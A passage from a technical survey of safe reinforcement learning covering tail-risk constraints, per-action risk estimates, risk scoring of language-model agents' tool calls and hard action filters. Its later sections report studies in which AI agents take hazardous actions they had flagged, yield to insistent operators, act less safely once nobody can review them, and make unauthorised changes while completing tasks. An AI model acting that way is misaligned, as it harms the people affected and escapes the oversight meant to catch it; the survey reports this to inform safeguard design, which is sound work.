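| WCSAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on the average lowered the average cost, but the tail cost was more than twice as high as with no limit. WCSAC brought the tail cost within the limit, but its return was much lower. WCSAC's worst 10% of episodes account for nearly all of its cost, so in this task, too, the tail limit of 15 amounted to an average limit of about 1.5.

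Penalising the tail can also stop a policy from learning the task. McCarthy and colleagues built a maze with a short path and a long one, and set a cost limit of 5. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. If a guard appears 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but it costs 20 in the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long path meets the limit on the tail. SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in all ten training runs, while WCSAC found the long path in six. In the other four, WCSAC took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimated costs on the long path, which discouraged exploration.

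The paper proposes Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), which trains several critics and collects data with a separate, more exploratory policy. Where the critics disagree, that policy gives more weight to the higher estimates of reward and the lower estimates of cost. ORAC found the long path in all ten runs. When a guard was present 10% of the time, ORAC succeeded in eight runs and WCSAC in three.

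### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An almost-sure constraint calls for a different approach, because the right action depends on how much cost the episode has already run up. A robot with 20 units left can cut the corner of a hazard, while one with half a unit left has to go around. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining share of the budget to the state. Ignoring discounting, it follows the rule

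z₀ = 1, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d.

If z falls below zero, the episode is over budget, and a fixed penalty replaces the ordinary reward at every step from then on. This changes only the task, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

If the penalty were infinite, any chance of an overrun would make the expected result infinitely bad, so a policy with a finite expected result would have to stay within budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove this assuming that such a policy exists, but it may not exist if chance alone can push an episode over budget. Real training needs a finite penalty, so a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough chance of an overrun. An overrun near the end of an episode incurs less penalty because fewer steps remain to penalise.

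When the task was to swing up a simulated pendulum, the modified versions of three algorithms stayed within budget in every test episode, whereas the methods that limit average cost did not. On a simulated double pendulum, the methods that limit the average offset high costs from some starting positions with low costs from others, much as a language model's very safe answers can offset its unsafe ones. In a navigation task, a few episodes of Sauté RL still went over budget. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and above brought some back, probably for numerical reasons. Sauté RL doesn't prevent overruns during training.

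### How costly the worst episodes are in practice

Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually report only average cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, published in October 2026, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming measured the tails of the cost distributions for five standard algorithms that limit average cost. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian use a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS enforce the same limit through different policy updates.

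The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot problems. In PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, a small robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. In PointButton1, the robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, a violation usually adds 1 to the cost at each step, and the cost budget is 25 per episode. Each trained policy was tested on 100 episodes, each with a new layout, so CVaR 0.1 is the average cost of the ten worst episodes.

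| Task | Algorithm | CVaR 0.1 | CVaR 0.1 ÷ budget | Average cost | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
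| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

Tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies were also over budget on average, so an ordinary evaluation of average cost would have detected the problem. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1. Its average cost of 19 was within budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost. It also earned only about a ninth of the return of the best methods.

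Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs:

- *Feasibility gating* trains a critic to predict the worst future violation. In some versions the policy pursues reward only where the critic predicts that it can stay safe.
- *Budget as state* is the Sauté RL method.
- *The tail-driven Lagrangian* keeps an ordinary critic for average cost and adjusts λ by the tail of the last ten training episodes. With ten episodes, CVaR 0.1 is just the single highest cost.
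- *The quantile critic* penalises the upper quantiles of predicted cost for each state and action.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell toward zero, but on PointGoal1 CVaR 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where two of the families were tested, it was between 200 and 420. One plausible reason is that a robot that stops making progress inside a hazard keeps incurring cost at every step. Consistent with this, the costliest episodes built up their cost over long stretches rather than in a single bad moment.

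A further comparison added locomotion tasks, where simulated walking and running robots incur a cost of 1 for every time step they spend above a speed limit. It also included OQ-SAC, a new method adapted from ORAC that uses quantile critics, optimistic data collection and a fixed λ chosen separately for each task.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR 0.1 | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR 0.1 |
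|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

In locomotion, OQ-SAC kept the tail within budget in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. No method did so on any navigation task. In PointPush1, both methods in the table were within budget on average, at 20 and 8, but their tails were far above it.

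Controlling the tail in locomotion did not require a tail constraint. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost was just as safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian was also as safe when its internal budget was 10 or 5 instead of 25, though each setting was trained only once. OQ-SAC's fixed λ may matter more than its quantiles, since it cannot drift to zero when average cost is under budget. The experiments don't separate these effects.

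Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its tail only if episodes that are both safe and rewarding happen often enough. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

A policy that is safe in most episodes can still have a high cost in its worst ones. In a test that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, the policy trained with two hazards stayed within budget in 94% of episodes but had a CVaR 0.1 of 116. Its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, return was 6.8 and CVaR was 397.

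The results fit the explanation, but the evidence for it is only correlational. At least one method controlled the tail on each of the four locomotion tasks, and none did on any navigation task, but the two groups of tasks differ in many ways besides how often safe, rewarding episodes occur. Most results are based on three training runs, the study of stronger constraints used one run per setting, and each tail estimate is based on ten episodes.

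Tails in navigation also appear to be controllable under easier conditions. McCarthy and colleagues used modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10. On PointGoal1, ORAC had an average cost of 10.0 in its worst 25% of episodes and a return of 32.8, while SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 31.0 and a return of 35.1. On PointButton1, ORAC slightly exceeded the budget, at 12.7. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps, five times as many as Tetteh and Fleming, and limited a much less extreme tail. Either difference could explain the better result.

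### Indirect signals of tail risk

Because tails are hard to estimate from few episodes, some methods use other signals. SteinGate, by Chemingui and colleagues, compares recent episode costs with a *reference distribution* that the designer considers safe. It divides each cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The reference specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may reach the cap, and how the rest should be distributed. SteinGate uses *kernelized Stein discrepancy* to compare the observed costs between zero and the cap with that part of the reference. It then adds up the differences, ignoring any excess of zero-cost episodes or shortfall of episodes at the cap. The next update optimizes only reward if the total is low enough and only reduces cost if it isn't, so no single update trades reward off against cost.

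In the last fifth of training on PointGoal1, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes were within budget, compared with 25.8% for CPO. In the episodes within budget, SteinGate earned 9.8 on average and CPO earned 19.2. EVO, which models extreme costs directly, was as safe as SteinGate but earned only 3.7.

Chemingui and colleagues call the share of episodes within budget "tail feasibility", but it measures only how often overruns happen. Because costs are capped at the budget, an episode that costs 26 counts the same as one that costs 1,000. If the remaining 1.3% of episodes each cost 1,000, they would add 130 to CVaR 0.1. The result therefore doesn't contradict Tetteh and Fleming's finding for the same task. SteinGate also trained for ten times as many steps. It bases its decisions on small samples. Each update on this task uses 16 episodes, so an overrun with a probability of 1% appears in only about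 15% of batches.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) keep the limit on average cost and add a penalty for uncertainty. They train five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalise actions on which the critics disagree. The penalty's size comes from a formula for pricing financial options, which here reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the five predictions. To check that disagreement reflects missing data, they deleted one region from the training data and retrained the critics, which then disagreed more in that region.

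The comparison covered seven methods and five tasks, with five training runs each. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the budget on average but exceeded it in the measured tail, which is only the highest cost in 20 test episodes. No other method beat BCPPO on both average return and average tail cost in any task. The tasks use an artificial cost.

Disagreement among the critics is a poor guide to a danger that they all predict accurately. If all five correctly predict the average cost of an action that injures someone 0.4% of the time, the penalty is almost zero because they agree. The penalty also has no effect when λ is zero, so the problem of the slack budget returns. On the Ant task, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates.

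### What 100 test episodes can show

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.03 and n = 100 this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A policy with no failures in 100 episodes could therefore still fail in nearly 3% of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general the upper bound is about 3/n:

| Test episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
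|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The 200 clean episodes on HalfCheetah are thus compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. No number of tests can confirm that a policy meets an almost-sure constraint. The bounds also assume that the test conditions match the conditions in which the policy is used. Episodes from several training runs can't be pooled into one large test, because each run produces a different policy.

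Tail severity is even harder to measure. A policy that always takes action A has a true CVaR 0.1 of 41. In a test of 100 episodes, the measured value is about 1 if there are no injuries, which happens about two times in three, and about 101 if there is one. No test of this size can give a result near 41. Measured tails like those in PointGoal1 are more reliable because high costs are common there, but we can learn little from them about disasters that happen once in 1,000 episodes.

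Even a perfect measurement of the tail does not settle whether to carry out the next action. The earlier policy is harmless except in one rare state, where it injures someone half the time. If that state comes up in one episode in 1,000, the policy's average cost is 0.5 and its CVaR 0.1 is 5, so it meets both limits with a budget of 5. Neither limit then gives a reason to stop an action in that state, even though it has a 50% chance of injuring someone.

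## Measuring the risk of a single action

To stop an action like that one, a program has to estimate the action's risk before carrying it out. Researchers use the word "risk" for at least five quantities, and an action can look safe by one measure and dangerous by another.

### Five meanings of risk

We write s for the current state and a for the proposed action, and assume that the policy π chooses every later action. The cost is c₀ at this step, c₁ at the next step, and so on.

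The *immediate cost* covers this step alone:

E[c₀ | s, a]

Measuring an action's risk only by its immediate harm misses any harm that comes later. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the example of a car travelling fast on a slippery surface. Accelerating may cause no harm at the time, even if the car can no longer stop before the barrier ahead.

The *violation probability* is the chance of at least one violation within the next H steps:

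P(cₖ > 0 for some k ≤ H | s, a, π)

If the car will hit the barrier in 30 steps and H is 10, this probability is zero. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for a robot arm. It adds up the discounted probabilities of a violation at each of the next H steps. The total can exceed the true probability because it counts repeated violations more than once.

The *expected future cost* also takes severity into account:

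E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | s, a, π]

Suppose each step a robot spends in a hazard has a cost of 1. One action has a 50% chance of putting the robot there for a single step, and another has a 1% chance of trapping it there for 200 steps. The first action is 50 times as likely to cause a violation, but its expected undiscounted cost is 0.5, compared with 2 for the second.

An *upper quantile of future cost* describes a bad outcome instead of the average one. With Z for the total future cost, the q-quantile is

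the smallest z such that P(Z ≤ z | s, a, π) ≥ q.

In the four-action example, A has a lower 0.95-quantile than B (0 versus 10) because A does no harm 98.6% of the time. But A has a higher expected cost (4.1 versus 1.3) and a higher CVaR 0.05 (82 versus 19.9).

The CVaR of a single action can differ greatly from the CVaR of whole episodes. The WCSAC baseline in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* uses the CVaR of single actions in training, while the evaluation measures the CVaR of whole episodes. For the policy that is harmless except in one rare state, CVaR 0.1 is 5 over episodes but 1,000 for the dangerous action in that state.

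*Recoverability* is whether any later actions could still prevent a failure. Let h(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the system has failed. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the standard formula from control theory,

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(s′) is negative, failure is certain after that action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. The formula assumes that each action has a single certain result, so a world with chance in it needs a probability of recovery instead.

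A state can be recoverable and still very risky. Suppose a car can avoid a crash by braking now, but its policy brakes only 70% of the time, and the car crashes otherwise. The violation probability under this policy is 30%, even though the state is recoverable.

### The estimate depends on later actions

If further training makes the policy brake 99% of the time, the risk of the action that brought the car there falls from 30% to 1%, even though the road and the car have not changed. Every measure except immediate cost depends on what happens next. An estimate learned from an old policy's behavior can therefore be wrong for a new one, and a filter that blocks later actions changes the risk of earlier ones.

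Recoverability is independent of the trained policy only because it assumes the best possible later actions. It is a useful guide if a controller capable of those actions can take over, but otherwise it overestimates how safe the action is.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared three estimates of risk for a robot: the expected cost under its exploring policy, the expected cost under a recovery policy trained to minimise cost, and the distance to an obstacle. It preferred the first. It argued that distance is a weak estimate because it depends only on the state, not on the action. A robot facing a wall is equally close to the wall whether it is about to drive forward or turn away.

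### Why keep the risks separate

In the four-action example, B's risks of injury and damage, weighted by severity, add up to 1.3. B therefore passes a limit of 1.5 on the weighted sum, but its damage risk of 0.08 exceeds a separate limit of 0.05 on damage.

Lowering the limit on the sum to 1 would reject B and keep C, but it would also reject some acceptable actions. Suppose the separate limits are 0.001 for injury and 0.05 for damage. An action with an injury risk of 0.001 and a damage risk of 0.03 meets both limits, but its weighted sum is 1.3, the same as B's. No limit on the sum can accept this action and reject B. Other weights would separate the two, but any weighted sum allows a higher risk of one harm when the risk of another is low.

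A "risk vector" is a list of estimates, one for each kind of harm. The term is not settled, and most systems use a single score. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives each action of a language-model agent one risk level, from none to critical. *NEXUS* (2026) computes a single score for an agent's plan from nine features, including its length and whether it contains irreversible steps. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts one score for immediate hazards and another for risk that builds up over several steps, and combines them.

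Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue for measuring different kinds of harm separately. A single session with a bank's customer-service agent might expose records, misdirect money and break a compliance rule. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between an exposed record and a dollar, and think that choosing one anyway hides a value judgement in a constant. Their rule sets a tail limit for each kind of harm and also limits the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. The rule covers whole sessions, but the argument applies equally to single actions.

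Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, use a vector of tail risks in planning. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state and explores the promising ones further. Their version estimates a separate CVaR for each kind of cost and gives each its own limit and Lagrange multiplier. It then subtracts the CVaRs, weighted by the multipliers, from the action's estimated reward. This penalizes risky actions but never rules them out, so enough reward can still outweigh any risk. Because the weighted risks are added together, a lower risk of one harm can also offset a higher risk of another when the search compares two actions in the same state.

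Zhang and colleagues derive a bound suggesting that such a search needs only about 60% more simulated visits to estimate ten kinds of cost than to estimate one, if the allowed chance of error is 5%. In the same bound, going from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% raises the number of visits a hundredfold. Their driving experiments do not test a vector of costs, however. They add a crash and all lesser penalties into one cost per step and cap it at 1, so enough minor penalties can count as much as a crash. On a simulated highway, CVaR 0.1 of that combined cost was 0.298 for their search, compared with 0.695 for ordinary tree search.

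### The case for a single score

Harms sometimes have to be traded off against each other, and separate limits do this with hard cutoffs. Under the limits above, an action with an injury risk of 0.0011 and no damage risk fails, while one with an injury risk of 0.001 and a damage risk of 0.05 passes, even though its expected harm is higher at the severities in the example (1.5 against 1.1).

A long list of limits can also leave no action that passes them all. If 90% of actions pass each of ten limits, independently of the others, only 35% pass all ten. In the four-action example, an injury limit of 0.0004 alone rules out every action except stopping.

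These are serious objections, but a single score requires the same judgements and makes them harder to inspect. A damage limit of 0.05 means the same thing whatever the injury limit is, whereas changing one weight in a sum changes how much of every other harm is acceptable. If no action meets the limits, a person can see which limit is ruling actions out and decide whether to relax it.

A designer can also use limits to decide which actions are allowed and a score to choose among them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) takes roughly this approach for AI agents in companies. For each threat, it estimates a likelihood and a list of impacts, such as lost confidentiality or lost availability. It then uses weights to combine these into one risk figure, which ranks the permitted actions and determines when a person should review them. Hard security requirements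 are not part of this figure, so a poor risk estimate cannot authorise a forbidden action.

A single number can preserve separate limits if it is the largest ratio of any risk to its limit. An action fails if this number is above 1, so B fails because its ratio for damage is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. The disagreement is over whether a low risk of one harm should excuse a high risk of another. It seems better not to allow that by default for harms as different as a dented fence and an injured person.

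### Learning the estimates from outcomes

A critic can learn these quantities from records of past steps, each labelled with whether a violation occurred. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train a network to predict the first violation. For each recorded step, the training target is

- 1, if the step had a violation
- 0, if the episode ended there without one
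- γ times the network's own estimate for the next state, otherwise

With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 at the violation, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. Repeated training propagates these risk estimates back to states where nothing has gone wrong yet. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses the same recursion but estimates the risk of a state and action together, which a filter needs to compare actions.

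If the estimates are exact, they equal the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps until the first violation and episodes without one count as zero. This average is not a plain probability. With γ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.1 could mean a 10% chance of a violation now or a certain violation about 22 steps away, and a limit of 0.1 would treat the two alike.

The first-violation estimate also ignores severity and everything after the first violation. To learn expected future cost instead, one sets the target to the actual cost plus γ times the next estimate, without stopping at the first violation. Simsir and colleagues use both risk and cost during training. The predicted risk of the next state reduces the reward, and the average cost of recent episodes determines by how much.

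Quantile critics, which already had to be trained for the tail constraints, are more sensitive to how they are trained. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds noise when training its reward critics, but found that the same noise made the cost critic's CVaR estimates inaccurate and led to violations.

All these methods need examples of the harm, and a method that estimates a vector of harms needs examples of each one. Li and colleagues therefore trained on demonstrations of failures as well as successes. Their network learns to predict the next state and whether it violates a constraint. Before each action, it predicts the next few steps under the current policy and adds up the predicted violations. If the total is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. On a real robot arm, in tasks such as pushing fragile objects, this reduced failures by 73.1% on average during further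 training. The reduction depends on both the estimate and the recovery policy, so it does not show how accurate the estimate was.

Another remedy is to overestimate the risk on purpose. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested a critic of this kind on a simple simulated system where the true answer was known, and its estimates were cautious, as intended. A filter that uses such a critic will also reject more safe actions.

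### Scoring the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to search a database, send an email or transfer money. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, score each proposed call as

risk = probability that the call is wrong × consequence if it is wrong.

The consequence is a number between 0 and 1. It starts from a fixed severity for each tool, based on facts such as whether the tool can change data or move money, and scales with the number of records or the amount involved. If a search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with consequences of 0.05 and 0.9, their risks are 0.01 and 0.18. But a one-in-1,000 chance of the worst possible consequence has a risk of only 0.001, a tenth of the search's.

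CASEL sorts calls into read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible, and uses this class to determine which checks are available rather than multiplying reversibility into the score. For example, an irreversible call can never be tried in an isolated copy of the system, but it can go to a person for approval. The program then picks the option with the lowest sum of remaining risk and the burden of checking.

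The evaluation was a simulation with 20-step tasks, in which the effectiveness of every check was an assumption. With no checks, 32.76% of tasks included a seriously harmful error. The other methods all had the same computing budget for checks:

| Method | Tasks with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by probability of error | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
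| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification as the only check | 15.53% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from taking consequences into account. CASEL's more elaborate method of choosing checks did not reduce harm more than the plain product did, though it needed fewer human approvals. The results also depend on unbiased estimates. Halving every probability estimate raised CASEL's rate to 16.6%, and halving every consequence estimate raised it to 18.8%.

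Nagaraj and Lee use a similar product of probability, severity and reach, where reach is how many records, accounts or dollars the agent can affect. They put reversibility inside severity:

severity = size of the harm × (1 − share recovered)

The share of the loss recovered is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If a bank notices 80% of mistaken payments in time and can reverse 75% of those, it recovers 60% of the loss on average. For data that has already leaked, the share is zero. Irreversible harm is therefore treated separately, with its own limit.

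Multiplying the average values of these factors can give a badly wrong estimate of expected loss. In their simulation, an attack on the agent simultaneously makes harmful actions more likely, makes recovery less likely and increases reach. The product of the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775, 2.12 times as much. The parameters are illustrative, but the problem is general. An estimator that cannot detect whether an attack is under way should average the product over both possibilities instead of multiplying the averages.

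Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, list six features that make an agent's action more or less risky:

- *harm intensity*: how harmful the action's direct result is
- *scale*: how many people or systems it touches
- *target susceptibility*: how vulnerable or sensitive they are
- *system dependency*: how much else relies on the affected part
- *oversight*: whether anyone can review or stop the action before it takes effect
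- *reversibility*: whether anyone can undo it afterwards

These dimensions are for building test cases and do not provide a formula for a score. They are still a useful checklist, since an estimate that does not respond to one of them will miss some dangerous actions. Oversight differs from the others because it concerns an action's surroundings more than the harm the action does.

### How well language models judge actions

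A language model can also be the estimator, reading a proposed action and judging whether it is safe. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of actions by robots and other embodied agents, the best model was right 92.6% of the time and missed about one unsafe action in 12. Several larger models, including GPT-4.1, were right only slightly more than 75% of the time.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested how well models judge the actions of agents that operate a desktop computer. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model matched 79.9% of the labels, but did much worse when the danger came from the state of the computer, such as an extra file that the obvious next step would overwrite. As a live check on 45 tasks, it reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks.

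High accuracy can be misleading when most actions are harmless. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the risk level of a model's next tool call from its internal activity, and they were right 90.3% and 88.5% of the time on two models. For the first model, however, always answering "low" would have been right at least 83% of the time. Both classifiers did much worse on medium-risk calls.

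Judging a single step is also harder than judging a whole record. In *HINTBench* (2026), several strong models scored above 80 out of 100 at detecting that an agent's record contained a risk, but scored much lower at finding the step responsible. A filter has to judge single steps, and it has to do so before it knows how the episode ends. It also has to rank the available actions, which is a different skill from recognising a dangerous state.

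### Whether models act on what they know

A model can recognise a risk and still take it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built three tests from the same 328 risky episodes. Models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about a short description of the situation, and 60.3% to 88.4% of the time when shown the full record of the agent's actions. When placed in the agent's situation, they acted safely only 4.8% to 25.6% of the time.

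The gap is large, but the first two figures make the models look better than they are. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The third test was strict because only the top score on a scale from 0 to 3 counted as safe. That scale also combined the likelihood of harm with its severity. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also old now.

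Newer models do better, though the gap remains. Shang and colleagues gave 20 models 1,249 partly completed tasks and asked for the next action. When there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, the leading models acted unsafely only 5.4% to 7.4% of the time. When there was none, and the right response was to pause, refuse or suggest something else, they acted unsafely 26.8% to 40.0% of the time. For other open-weight models, the rate was 57.9% to 82.6%. In one of the weaker models, about half of the actions were unsafe even when its reasoning had included the likely consequences.

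Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely, 45 became unsafe once nobody could review the action first. In one scenario, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent the same data after the user approved in advance and became unavailable. Language models scored the actions, and their safety judgments matched people's in 78.6% of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain.

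The most recent evidence comes from *SayDo* (Alt, November 2026), which gave six current models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one scene, the instruction was to put anything that needs to be kept cold in the fridge, but one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for reagents. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when answering questions in a chat, and in 47% when controlling a simulated robot arm. These figures include episodes where the model first declined and then gave in to an insistent operator.

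Only the three open-weight models became less safe when they controlled the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of unsafe episodes rose from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate stayed between 11% and 31% across all settings, with no clear trend, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10%. Across all models and settings, the model had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 had done so in all but one of its unsafe episodes. Better hazard recognition alone would therefore have prevented only a minority of these models' unsafe actions.

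Completing the task does not show that a run was safe either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found that in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made a change nobody had authorised.

A separate check can help if a model judges actions better than it chooses them. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, using a simplified description of the situation, and send risky ones back for revision. The share of safe outcomes rose from 9.1% to 72.3% for GPT-4o and from 18.3% to 79.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding safety instructions to the prompt alone gave 53.6% and 55.2%, respectively. Since every test case was risky, these figures do not account for safe actions the check might wrongly reject.

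## Rejecting actions above a risk limit

A designer can screen actions with a fixed rule instead of a second model's judgement, which Tang and colleagues relied on. A *hard filter* blocks every action whose risk estimate exceeds a limit, whatever the action's reward.

### The procedure

Each step of an episode goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. An estimator predicts the action's risk vector, with an entry ρᵢ(s, a) for each kind of harm i.
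3. The filter compares every entry with its own limit ℓᵢ. If ρᵢ(s, a) ≤ ℓᵢ for all of them, the program executes a.
4. If any entry is above its limit, the filter rejects a, and the program has to find another action.

There are four common ways to find one:

- *Resampling* draws from the policy again until an action passes.
- *Taking the best remaining action* means scoring a list of candidates, dropping those that fail and executing the one with the highest predicted reward.
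- *Correction* changes the action to the nearest one that passes, which suits continuous actions such as a speed or a dose.
- A *fallback* is a fixed action, such as stopping, or a separate backup policy that takes over.

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared replacement and correction with *masking*, which removes unacceptable actions before the policy chooses. Replacement did best in the survey's benchmarks. For correction, the survey suggests moving the action some distance inside the acceptable region instead of to its edge, where a small error in the estimate can mean that the action is actually unacceptable.

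A fallback has to be safe in the state where the program uses it. Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, built a supervisor that makes small adjustments to the commands of a simulated drone's autopilot. "No adjustment" is always an option, so the filter never runs out of actions. This works because the autopilot can fly the drone without help, but a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing or stop. Their filter also allows an adjustment that fails the checks if its overall score is at least as good as that of no adjustment, and the program skips the filter in some of the worst wind conditions.

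### The four-action example

With the same limits as before, 0.001 for injury and 0.05 for property damage, A fails on injury and B on damage, so only C and D remain. The results then depend heavily on what the program does after a rejection:

| Response to a rejected action | Average reward | Chance of an injury in 1,000 decisions | Expected damage events in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.96 | 93% | 32 |
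| Resample until an action passes | 5.60 | 36% | 18 |
| Take the best remaining action (C) | 6.00 | 39% | 20 |
| Fall back on stopping (D) | 2.36 | 4% | 2 |

Resampling raises the policy's probabilities for C and D from 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.9 and 0.1, a large change that can cause problems of its own. It takes ten draws on average to get C or D.

The test does not use the cost budget. A fails because its injury risk of 0.004 exceeds the limit of 0.001, and neither number depends on the budget, the policy's average cost or how many harmless episodes came before. The unfiltered policy's average cost is 2.09 below the budget, but A would fail even if the budget were doubled.

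### Penalties and soft reweighting

A penalty lets a high reward outweigh risk. Suppose the program subtracts four times the expected cost from each action's reward. C then scores highest, at 3.2, so the penalty leads to the same choice as the filter. But if A's reward rose from 10 to 20, A would score 3.6 and be chosen, even though its injury risk would be unchanged and the filter would still reject it.

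*Soft reweighting* makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out. One version multiplies an action's probability by e⁻ˣ, where x is how far the action's largest ratio of risk to limit exceeds 1. A's injury risk is four times its limit, so A's factor is e⁻³, or about 0.05. B's damage risk is 1.6 times its limit, so B's factor is about 0.55. The rescaled probabilities are 10% for A, 56% for B, 31% for C and 3% for D.

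The chance of an injury in 1,000 decisions falls from 93% to 57%, but the expected number of damage events rises from 32 to 52 because much of A's probability moves to B. A steeper factor would reduce this effect, and an infinitely steep one would turn the soft rule into the hard one. With a soft rule, a small error in an estimate near the risk limit changes the probabilities only slightly, whereas with a hard rule it can switch an action from accepted to rejected.

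### What the filter guarantees

If the estimates are correct and at least one action passes in every state that the program reaches, no executed action has a risk above its limit. Limits on average cost and CVaR both missed a policy that is dangerous only in one rare state. The filter blocks the dangerous action in that state, however rarely the state comes up, because the action's injury risk of 0.5 is 500 times the limit.

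Both conditions can fail. An injury estimate that is too low by 0.003 is enough to let A through. Checking actions one at a time also does not ensure that there will be an acceptable action in the next state.

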